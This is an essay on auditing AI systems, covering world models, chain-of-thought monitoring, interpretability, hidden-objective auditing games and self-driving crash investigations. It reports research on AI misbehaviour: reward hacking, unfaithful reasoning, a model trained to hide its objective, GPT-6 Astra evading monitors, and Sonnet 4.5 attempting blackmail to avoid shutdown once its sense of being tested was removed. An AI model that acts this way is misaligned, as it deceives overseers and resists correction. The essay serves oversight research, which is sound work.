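A more radical option is to write the world model as a program. One line might be `if tilt > 25 and fill > 0.8: spilled = True`. An auditor can read the rule, test it separately and correct a threshold without retraining anything. In *WorldCoder* (2024), Hao Tang, Darren Key and Kevin Ellis had a language model write such programs in Python and revise them until they matched the agent's observations. They tested the method on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, small grid worlds and a text-based household game.

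*PoE-World* (2025), by Wasu Top Piriyakulkij and colleagues, extends the approach to the Atari games Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Its world model combines many small weighted programs, each describing one regularity. This model handles uncertainty better than a single program and can be learned from few observations, but a reader has to understand how the programs combine as well as what each one does.

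These systems work on descriptions of objects and positions instead of raw images. In a real kitchen, they would need a network to produce the descriptions, and that network could misread a glass cup or omit the laptop. They would also need rules for wet surfaces, flexible lids and people's elbows, which programmers have struggled to write for decades. VPTwin checks each plan with both a physics simulator and a learned video model, which is probably a more realistic approach for robots in the near term.

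### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed a stricter use of explicit models in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their framework has a world model that describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification that states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that produces an auditable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

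For the coffee robot, the specification might limit the probability of spilling more than 5 ml to 1 in 10,000 per trip. Any planner, including an end-to-end model, could propose a movement, but the robot would carry it out only with a valid proof that it meets the specification. Auditors then wouldn't need to understand how the planner works. Even if the planner had learned to exploit errors in its own model, it couldn't get an unsafe movement approved as long as the proof and the world model behind it were correct.

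The difficulty moves to the world model and the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component. World models range from black-box networks to models that human experts understand and have reviewed, and verification ranges from ordinary testing to formal proof. When a proof relies on a learned black-box model, all of the model's errors carry over into the proof. For example, if the model doesn't represent the laptop, the verifier can certify the route over the keyboard as safe.

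Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that this gap will remain for most of the dangers people worry about, because a proof covers only the model, and nobody can write an accurate enough model of people, biology or whole societies. His objection is much weaker for a narrow machine in a controlled space, such as a robot arm behind a barrier, because engineers already have good models of its motion.

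Such proofs also take a lot of work. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in *seL4* (2009) that proving the correctness of a small operating-system kernel, about 8,700 lines of C, took some 200,000 lines of proof and about 20 person-years. They did not have to model cameras, liquids or people. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to do much of the modelling and proving, which is plausible because checking a finished proof is far easier than finding one. People would still have to decide whether the specification describes what they want. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency allocated £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme on this approach.

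### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues propose a Scientist AI that has a world model but no goals of its own. One part generates theories that could explain the data, and another answers questions by estimating probabilities under those theories. In LeCun's terms, they keep the predictor and remove the cost and the planner, because they consider goal-seeking the main source of danger. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop the idea.

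Such a system could act as a guardrail for a separate agent by estimating how likely an action is to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues worked out the math for a cautious version in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). In simplified form, the guardrail considers every theory that is still plausible given the data and uses the one that gives the highest probability of harm. Here is a made-up example in which the coffee robot is about to lift an old cup.

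| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of a spill if it is true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The cup is sound | 70% | 0.1% |
| The handle is loose | 25% | 2% |
| The base is cracked | 5% | 60% |

The average chance of a spill is 0.07% + 0.5% + 3% ≈ 3.6%. With a limit of 5%, a guardrail that used the average would let the robot lift the cup. A guardrail that considered every theory with a probability of at least 5% would use the 60% and stop it. This more cautious rule protects against a danger that averaging would miss, but it also blocks many harmless actions, and lowering the probability threshold makes it block more of them. The experiments in the 2024 paper used a small simulated betting problem in which some choices set off an explosion, a very different setting from a kitchen.

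The separation from goals, like the other boundaries, depends on training. If developers rewarded the system for what happened after people acted on its answers, it could learn to give answers that steer events. It would then have a goal, though nobody had added a cost module. An auditor would again start with the training code and look for any signal that depends on the consequences of an answer. The network that estimates the probabilities would still be as hard to interpret as any other, so the auditor would also need to check its estimates against observed outcomes.

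## Asking the same questions of an end-to-end model

Suppose a language model, rather than a planner, controls the coffee robot. It receives the camera image and the instruction, writes some reasoning and outputs a movement command. It has no cost module to read, no list of rejected routes and no boundaries between modules to protect. The auditor still wants to know what position the model represents for the cup, what it will do next, what its goal is and how to stop it from spilling the coffee. By late 2026, researchers could partly answer each of these questions, and in some respects could read language models better than they could read a JEPA.

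### What the chain of thought shows

Before the arm moves, the model might write that the kettle is in the way and that the arm should lift the cup over it. Anyone can read this text without a probe or a decoder. The text also includes a reason for the detour, and the planner's log does not.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains why a language model's written reasoning can be informative. Its main argument is that a model has to write its reasoning down when a task is hard enough. Nearly all leading language models are Transformers, which pass information up through a fixed stack of layers each time they produce a token (a word or part of a word). A result from a top layer can reach the bottom layers only if the model writes it as a token and then reads that token.

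As a simplified example, suppose each of a model's 60 layers does one step of reasoning and a task needs 200 steps in a row. The model needs at least four passes through its layers, so it has to write at least three tokens between passes, and those tokens are part of the computation. People can usually understand them because the model learned to write from human text.

Models also tend to write out reasoning when they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues point to models that wrote phrases such as "Let's hack" while exploiting flaws in their training tasks. This habit is less dependable than a model's need to write out its reasoning to do a task. Auditors of a coffee robot may have to rely on the habit, because moving a cup 30 cm probably doesn't take 200 steps of reasoning.

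Written reasoning can also be wrong about why the model chose its answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues biased models towards wrong answers, for instance by arranging the example questions so that the correct option was always "(A)". The models often chose the suggested answer and wrote an explanation that didn't mention the pattern. *What's the plan?* (2026) treats this as evidence of hidden planning, on the grounds that the model must already have a candidate answer before it writes the justification.

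An auditor can easily read an end-to-end model's chain of thought but can't assume that it caused the action. A planner's log does record what determined the choice, though it is hard to read.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two measures that a developer can easily track by having another language model grade the text. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning someone would need to reach the same answer. Turpin's models would do well on legibility and might also do well on coverage, because a made-up justification can be complete. To find out whether the text affects the answer, an engineer has to change the text and see whether the answer changes, a test that Korbak and colleagues also recommend.

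### Monitorability can decline

Korbak and colleagues warn that developers could lose this source of evidence. Reinforcement learning rewards correct results however the model reaches them, so heavy use of it may cause the reasoning text to drift away from ordinary English. Training the text to look good could make it less faithful to the model's actual reasoning. New architectures could let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

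In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The Stack reported that the model card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial". OpenAI also found that Astra can sometimes evade monitors when testers push it to. The company says that preserving monitorability remains a core goal, but that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

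Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which run information through the same layers more than once before producing a token. In the example above, using the 60 layers twice would give 120 steps per pass, so the model would need to write only one token in between instead of three. If it used them four times, it would not need to write any tokens in between. The safety experts Fortune interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the design further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry standard on monitorability.

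A JEPA planner already does all its intermediate reasoning in latent states. Anyone who objects to looped Transformers because nobody can read their reasoning should also object to LeCun's design, unless its explicit actions and costs make up for this.

### Planned rhymes

Researchers can also look for plans inside the network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used a method called circuit tracing to examine Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Circuit tracing breaks the network's internal activity into features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable concept, and follows how some features influence others.

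When the model wrote rhyming poetry, features for possible rhyme words such as "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before it had written any of the next line. These features then influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. So although the model produces one token at a time, it had chosen how the line would end before starting it.

They could also change the model's answer by changing an intermediate step. To complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas and then answered "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California features, it answered "Sacramento". An auditor would want to make this kind of edit to the kettle's position in a JEPA, but the earlier experiments on video models did not go that far.

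The poems and capital cities are selected examples from one small model, so they show that this kind of planning happens but not how often. *What's the plan?* compares several language models and reports planning circuits similar to those in Haiku.

### Reading intermediate words with the J-lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, which Anthropic researchers tested mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It lists the words that the internal state at a given layer tends to make the model write, immediately or later.

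1. For 1,000 ordinary texts, measure how a tiny change in the internal state h[ℓ] at layer ℓ would change the state h[final] at the last layer, for the current token and all later ones.
2. Average these effects into a table of numbers, J[ℓ] = average of ∂h[final]/∂h[ℓ].
3. For a new text, multiply the internal state by J[ℓ] and apply the model's own final step, which turns an internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

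The averaging separates what a state tends to make the model say in general from what it does in one sentence. A language model already has a step that turns its internal numbers into words, so the auditor doesn't have to choose in advance which quantities to look for. This is an advantage over a JEPA, where an engineer needs labelled examples to train a probe for each quantity.

One test prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens listed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model used it, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the internal state. In a made-up model with state (4, 1, 7), where the first number measures "spider" and the second "ant", the swap would give (1, 4, 7). In the real model, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

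The same swap worked on a planned rhyme. After "The soldier marched into the night", the lens listed "fight" at the start of the next line, and the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the line ended in "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, from "coming" to "morning", so the planned ending was affecting the words leading up to it.

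Across 50 questions with one unspoken intermediate step, the swap produced the matching new answer 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. An auditor relying on the lens would therefore fail to control the answer in about a third of these simple cases.

The lens captures at most 10% of the internal state's variance. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the rest matters by splitting their representation of each intermediate concept into the part the lens can express and the remainder. Swapping the lens part changed the answer on 61% of trials, while swapping the much larger remainder did so on 28%. Most of that 28% came from later layers putting the concept back into the lens part, and the rate fell to 6% when the researchers blocked this.

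The model can do some tasks without using the representations that the lens reads. When it continued a passage with fixed-width lines, it broke them in about the right place, but no line length appeared in the lens. Swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When Gurnee and colleagues asked for the length of the same line, the number appeared in the lens, and the swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. A robot's practised movements may be more like breaking a line than answering a question about it, in which case the lens would miss them. The lens is also limited to concepts that fit in a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers.

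They also removed the lens content and measured the effect on school maths problems. Performance fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly. This is decent evidence that, in arithmetic, written reasoning replaces some of the computation the model would otherwise do in its internal state.

An auditor can use the lens to trace why a model did something. In one safety test, Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded a research team, and didn't mention them in its answer. At the position of those results, the lens listed "fake", "injection" and "fraud". The model had evidently classified the results as an attempt to manipulate it, which is a better explanation for the omission than a failure to read them.

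### Planning in a network without a planner

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in a network that learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. Pushing a box into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable, so a good player has to look ahead. The network takes in an 8 by 8 board and outputs a move. It has no separate world model or search procedure, and it learned only from reward, over 250 million moves.

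They reasoned that a plan in this game would specify, for each square, whether a box will leave it and in which direction. That gives five possible labels: up, down, left, right and never. They labeled the player's future path in a similar way. They got the true labels by playing the episode to the end and recording what happened.

The network has 32 internal numbers for each square in each layer. For each set of labels, Bush and colleagues trained a linear probe on 3,000 games to pick one of the five labels from those 32 numbers, then tested it on 1,000 other games. The probe has only 32 × 5 = 160 weights, so it has little capacity to work out a plan by itself. It did far better than a probe that received the board directly, which shows that the network had computed the plan.

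When drawn on the board, the labels form paths from boxes to targets. In one case, the internal plan starts with an obvious route that turns out to be blocked, and the network replaces it with a longer one. In others, the path grows backwards from the target or forwards from the box. The decoded plans often contain mistakes, such as a missing arrow. By editing the internal labels, Bush and colleagues could steer the network into forming and carrying out plans they chose, so the plans influence its moves.

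This is the closest an auditor has come to a plan log for an end-to-end network, but it depended on the network storing information about each square of the game in a matching place, and on the researchers being able to guess which labels a plan would use. Neither condition holds in a kitchen. The recovered plan is also an estimate, while a planner's log contains the exact actions the planner chose. Both kinds of plan can rest on a wrong prediction, even when the recovered one is decoded correctly, and this weakness produces adversarial plans.

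### Searching for a hidden objective

A language model has no formula that lists its objectives. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could still uncover them, using a game at Anthropic. One group trained a model with a known flaw and kept the flaw secret, and four teams tried to find it.

The flaw concerned reward models, the networks that imitate human ratings and score a language model's answers during training. The model first learned, from invented documents, that reward models have 52 odd biases, such as preferring recipes with chocolate. Further training rewarded it for exploiting 47 of these. It then began to exploit the other five too, along with biases it first read about in a prompt. So it had learned a general aim of doing whatever reward models score highly, not just 47 habits. The training also taught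 it not to admit this.

To succeed, a team had to explain the cause of one strange behaviour and list more than 90% of the biases.

| Team | Access | Result | Total researcher-hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Weights and training data | Found the objective | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Found the objective | 31 |
| 3 | The same, but without sparse autoencoders | Found the objective | 10 |
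| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Did not find it | More than 70 |

A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an internal state as a combination of a few features, which researchers label by looking at the texts that activate them. One person on Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with concerning behaviour, found a feature about reward-model biases, and from there found the invented documents. Team 3 made the model begin its answer with a supposedly hidden note and noticed repeated mentions of reward models. Searching for those words would have led the team to the documents, but it found them slightly earlier by spotting an unusual name they shared with another training example.

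Access to the training data made the difference. The invented documents made up only 0.01% of the text that the teams received, but once someone found one, the rest was easy. Marks and colleagues concede that this may have made the game unrealistically easy, since a real objective might not appear in any document. They also found that a simple search by meaning could have replaced the sparse autoencoder in the fastest solution. Team 4's result is more relevant to a regulator, because an outsider can usually only talk to the model.

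Reading a cost module takes minutes by comparison, but learning what the cost rewards in practice can also require experiments, as it did on TwoRoom.

### Later auditing games

Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) released a copy of the flawed model so that others could test methods on it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat the game without remembering earlier attempts.

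The test used 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. All were then trained, by one of two methods, not to admit it. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every run with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if at least one guess was right.

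| Tool given to the agent, besides ordinary chat | Success over all 56 models |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
| Another model writes many openings of raw text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Another model writes prompts that make the target write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Another model writes many first words for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Changing the internal state to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

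The three best tools use only the model's outputs. Tools that read or change internal states raised average success from 40% to 47% on the easiest group of models, but did slightly worse than ordinary chat on the models with the stronger training against confession. On the hardest group, the average success rate over all tools was 22%, and no tool improved on chat by more than about 2 percentage points.

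The agent sometimes failed to use evidence it had. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder listed features about programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. It also had no tool for searching the training data, which had been decisive for the human teams, so its low scores don't show what a well-equipped developer could do.

In a test on models with biases in clinical questions, *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that success at finding the bias through conversation alone was strongly correlated (ρ = 0.79) with how often the model mentioned the bias in its chain of thought. If other models write down less of their reasoning, as Astra does, this kind of audit will probably become harder. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also points out that researchers implanted all these behaviours through narrow training,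 and nobody knows whether tools that find them would find an aim that arose on its own.

Gurnee and colleagues tried the J-lens on the model from the original game. The lens showed the words "reward" and "bias" at the start of the model's answers, even to unrelated prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?", and never showed them in a comparison model without the hidden objective. But the researchers knew which words to count. An auditor who didn't would have to notice them among ordinary entries such as "chat" and "assistant".

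The lens also showed that good behaviour in a test can depend on recognising the test. In one staged scenario, Sonnet 4.5 has the opportunity to blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. It never did so in 180 runs, and it often wrote that the situation was a test. When the researchers removed about 30 concepts such as "fake" and "fictional" from its internal state, it wrote this in 3% of runs instead of 71%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 (7%). Anyone who certifies an agent from its behaviour in tests should want this check. It would be less necessary for an agent whose cost function doesn't depend on whether the scene looks staged.

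### Correcting a language model

The simplest correction is a new instruction, such as "keep the cup away from the laptop". It takes effect immediately, but nothing guarantees that the model will follow it in every situation. Developers who want a lasting change usually fine-tune the model, which adjusts weights the model also uses for many other tasks.

LeCun recommends reinforcement learning only when a plan fails to produce the predicted outcome, and then only to adjust the world model or the critic. Engineers can use the error to decide what to train. When a language model spills coffee, they can't tell from the result which weights were responsible, so training changes whichever weights reduce the failure on the examples.

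Gurnee and colleagues studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and whose cheating had spread to other kinds of bad behaviour. Safety training made it behave well in conversations, but it still behaved badly in programming tasks it did on its own, so a developer who tested only conversations would have missed the problem. On ordinary coding requests, the J-lens still listed words such as "secretly" and "trick", less often than before the safety training but far more often than in a clean model.

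Fine-tuning can also remove evidence of a behaviour without removing the behaviour. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues trained their models not to confess to their hidden behaviours. Confessions became much rarer, but every model still showed its hidden behaviour more than the original model did. This was the intended result, because the training examples included the behaviour, but a developer could accidentally get something similar by penalising admissions of a fault.

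Fine-tuning can have side effects far beyond the task. Jan Betley and colleagues, in *Training Large Language Models on Narrow Tasks Can Lead to Broad Misalignment* (2026), fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then gave harmful and deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code.

Knowledge editing aims to change one fact in a model without affecting anything else. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng and colleagues scrambled the name of a subject in the input, then restored the internal states one at a time to see which recovered the right answer. They used the result to choose a layer and calculated a small change to its weights. After such an edit, the model completed sentences as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome.

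Other researchers found three problems with this approach:

- Roi Cohen and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), found that edits often fail to change the facts that follow from the new one. A model might place the Eiffel Tower in Rome and still give directions to it from a Paris station.
- Peter Hase and colleagues, in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), found that knowing which layer stores a fact hardly helps to predict which layer is best to edit. Tracing a cause and correcting it are separate abilities here too.
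- Akshat Gupta and colleagues, in *Model Editing at Scale Leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), found that a long series of edits first erodes a model's other knowledge and eventually ruins it.

A fact about a tower is also much easier to target than a tendency to cheat, which no single sentence expresses. Gurnee and colleagues approached tendencies less directly, by training a model to state ethical principles if somebody interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved in conversations where nobody interrupted, and removing the new concepts from its internal state undid most of the improvement. An auditor could therefore see what the training had added and confirm that it caused the improvement, which isn't possible with ordinary fine-tuning.

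Developers also correct faults by changing how they train the next model. OpenAI changed the data and the grading for Astra. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, monitors flagged serious misaligned behaviour about half as often with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol. If those monitors relied on the chain of thought, some of the drop could come from Astra writing less there that they could flag.

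Anthropic reported in August 2026 that automated researchers, meaning AI agents that run experiments, had mitigated ten alignment failures. If agents can do this reliably, corrections will take much less effort, and engineers could test more of them. Auditors would still need to test each repair on situations that the agents did not use, as with the modular repairs.

### Do language models only map states to actions?

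LeCun claims on his slide that language-model agents only map states to actions. That description fits the design of the Sokoban network even better, since the network takes in a board and outputs a move. Yet its internal state contains information about where the boxes will go, and it switches from a blocked route to a longer one. The design alone therefore doesn't establish that a system can't anticipate the effects of its actions.

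The evidence about language models is weaker on this point, because a planned rhyme is the model's own future output. None of the experiments above tested whether a language model predicts how the world will respond to an action, such as whether a cup will tilt, before it moves an arm. Someone could test this by showing the model the same scene with a full and a half-full cup, finding the part of its internal state that differs, swapping that part between the two cases, and checking whether the movement command changes.

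A planner has to predict outcomes to choose an action, but a language model may predict them for an unfamiliar task and skip that step for a practised one, as with the line breaks. LeCun's design can also act without predicting outcomes when a compiled policy takes over from the planner. The Sokoban result gives auditors some hope in that case, because a network that learned to copy a planner may also have learned to plan. Probes might then recover some of what the planner would have logged.

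## Investigating accidents in self-driving cars

Driving is the closest thing to a field test of auditing, because companies have put both modular and end-to-end systems on public roads and official investigators have examined crashes involving both. Published reports on two modular systems trace a crash through the software, timed to fractions of a second. For end-to-end systems, the public record so far consists mostly of regulators' questions.

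### The driving pipeline

The classic self-driving system passes information through four modules.

1. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects, such as "pedestrian, 40 m ahead, 3 m left of our lane".
2. Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds.
3. Planning chooses a path and a speed that keep the car clear of those predicted positions.
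4. Control turns the path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

Engineers can build each module from neural networks, hand-written rules or a mixture. The modular design resembles LeCun's, except that its prediction module mainly forecasts what other road users will do rather than the consequences of the car's own actions. The modules also exchange named objects, which an investigator can compare with the video.

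An end-to-end driving network turns camera images into a path or steering commands, and its developers train it mostly on recordings of human driving. Tesla switched the city driving of its Full Self-Driving system (FSD) to such a network in early 2024, and claimed in the release notes that the network replaced more than 300,000 lines of C++ code. Despite its name, FSD needs human supervision.

### Tempe, March 2018

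On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's driving system killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. Uber gave its recorded data and a playback of the sensor readings to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame. The table condenses the log published in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

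| Seconds before impact | Perception: what is the object? | Prediction: where will it go? | Planning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path | No change |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown) | Stays still | No change |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still | No change |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | No change |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between still and next lane | No change |
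| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still | No change |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | No change |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane | Steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane | Emergency, but braking held back |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane | Warning sound, gradual slowing |

The sensors tracked the woman from the first row to the last, but whenever the perception module changed an object's label, the prediction module discarded the object's earlier positions. Suppose a person is 6 m from the car's lane and half a second later 5.3 m from it. Those two positions imply a walking speed of 1.4 m/s towards the lane. If the label changes in between, the prediction module has only one position and no speed, so it predicts that the object will stay still. When a vehicle or bicycle label lasted long enough to give a history, the module assumed that the object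 would follow its lane. The designers had given the system no way to predict that she would cross outside a crosswalk unless it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, which it never did.

The planner then made things worse. Uber defined an emergency as any situation that needed braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the system delayed braking for one second to avoid violent stops after false alarms, and did not alert the supervising employee during that second. If hard braking could no longer prevent the crash after that, the system only sounded a warning and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact.

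From 44 mph, stopping within Uber's braking limits takes about 41 m, so the car had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact. The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, almost a second too late. By then it had been receiving the pedestrian's positions for more than four seconds. A prediction module that kept those positions would probably have given the planner enough time, even with the wrong labels.

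The system reported no sensor or software failure during the trip. Each module did what its designers had specified, so an auditor who tested the modules against their specifications might have passed them all. The NTSB could still explain the crash, because the log used categories that people understand and Uber's engineers could state the rules that connected those categories.

The Volvo had another safeguard, its factory-fitted emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. The factory braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, so they may overstate how well the braking would have worked.

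The NTSB named the employee's inattention as the probable cause. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. The agency also blamed Uber's weak safety management, including poor supervision of its drivers. None of this is in the perception or planning log, so an investigation limited to the AI would have missed the main finding.

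Uber changed each of the faulty connections. The new software kept an object's history when its label changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and braked immediately even if it could only soften the crash. Uber also kept Volvo's braking on. When Uber reran the crash with software from September 2018, the system classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and braked in time.

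That rerun is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because Uber ran it itself. Uber also changed perception, prediction and planning together, so the result doesn't show which repair mattered. Replacing one module at a time, as in the planner experiments, would have shown that.

### San Francisco, October 2023

The second crash involved a driverless robotaxi from Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then drove about 20 feet with her underneath.

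In January 2024, Cruise filed a review of the case with California's utilities commission (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel had written it for the boards of Cruise and General Motors, with a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Exponent's staff spent several days at Cruise going through the perception, prediction and planning data frame by frame. Times are in seconds from the robotaxi's first contact with the pedestrian.

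| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| −38.3 | The lidar detects the pedestrian, and the system classifies her correctly |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her in the next lane |
| −1.17 | She separates from the Nissan |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane; after this, braking can't prevent contact |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi starts to brake, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| +1.78 | It comes to a stop |
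| +3.8 | Its traction control reacts to her body resisting the movement |
| +5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds puts the car into a fault state that orders an immediate stop |
| +8.8 | It stops for good |

The perception system worked correctly before the impact. The software checked whether the Nissan or the pedestrian would cross the robotaxi's path but did not consider that they might hit each other. Exponent counted this omission as a contributing factor, though it concluded that a careful human driver would probably not have avoided the collision.

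The drag had a different cause. After a collision, the system estimates which part of the car was hit and chooses a response. Here it misjudged the pedestrian's position and recorded a side collision, so it pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, where pulling over should have required no movement. But the edge of that lane was mislabelled on the map, so the system treated the spot as unacceptable and kept driving.

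The car moved because of two errors in different modules, and correcting either one would probably have kept it still. It finally stopped because one wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, not because the software recognized that a person was under the car. Her legs were visible to a side camera throughout, and the software detected them briefly but never classified or tracked them.

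Exponent declined to name a single root cause for the whole incident and wrote that it had too little time to evaluate every relevant part of the software. A commentary from Stanford Law School's centre for internet research (Stanford CIS, 2024) notes that the technical analysis is heavily redacted and that Exponent is known for working with defendants. In the public version, the section on how the system represented the moments around the impact is mostly blank. The investigation also couldn't establish exactly what Cruise's remote assistance staff saw that evening (Fortune, 2024).

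Good logs did not ensure that regulators learned the facts. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. In those briefings, Cruise played a video, or tried to, and didn't mention the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm working for Cruise and General Motors, concluded that Cruise had meant the video to "speak for itself" and that poor internet connections probably disrupted it in three meetings. The firm interviewed no regulators. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise's own statement, this was partly because the department believed the company had failed to disclose the dragging.

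The chief executive then resigned, nine executives lost their jobs and Cruise laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars in November 2023 so they would stay still after a similar collision. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later.

### What regulators have asked Tesla

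In October 2024, the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an inquiry into how FSD performs in glare, fog and airborne dust. By the end of the preliminary stage, NHTSA had counted nine crashes, one of them fatal. In March 2026 it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, which can lead to a recall. Transport Topics reported that the agency was concerned that FSD fails to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver.

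A separate inquiry covers traffic violations, such as driving through red lights or into oncoming lanes. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) cites 62 complaints, 14 crash-reporting entries and four media reports. For every incident with a confirmed or alleged crash, the agency wanted a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, including:

- how the system perceived and classified traffic lights, signs and lane markings, whether it was right, and whether this conflicted with the map
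- the manoeuvre and target lane that the system planned
- what it showed the driver, and when
- what the driver did with the steering wheel and pedals.

This is close to the table that the NTSB compiled for Tempe. An end-to-end system can supply some of it, since the car can log its planned path and the objects it draws on its screen. But the traffic light on the screen may come from an output that the network doesn't use to control the car. If the screen displayed a red light and the car drove through it, the log shows that some part of the software recognised the light, but not why the car didn't stop. NHTSA asked Tesla about conflicts between what the system indicates and what it plans to do.

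In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests about the visibility crashes. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks for driving logs, raw and annotated video, recreations of the driver's display, and drawings of the planned path with the surrounding road users. Tesla also had to assess whether a newer way of processing camera signals would have improved detection in each crash, or explain why it couldn't tell. Engineers can run that kind of test on an end-to-end network by feeding the recorded images to a new version and comparing the output.

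NHTSA's most useful requests may be those about training data. Tesla has two components that are meant to detect poor visibility, the Legacy Vision Failsafe and the Vision Failsafe Ranker. For each, NHTSA requested the size of the training and test sets, the number of examples with fog, glare or dust, the counts of correct detections, misses and false alarms, the threshold for triggering, and ten randomly chosen examples of every condition. If the training set contains almost no airborne dust, that could explain a miss without anyone having to decode the network. Training data also let the human teams at Anthropic find a language model's hidden objective.

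The agency relies on records written by people too. It asked Tesla for the emails, meeting notes and test results behind an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a vision-only system. It also asked why Tesla changed a visibility warning from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. Investigators would want such records whatever the car's architecture, because they show what the company knew.

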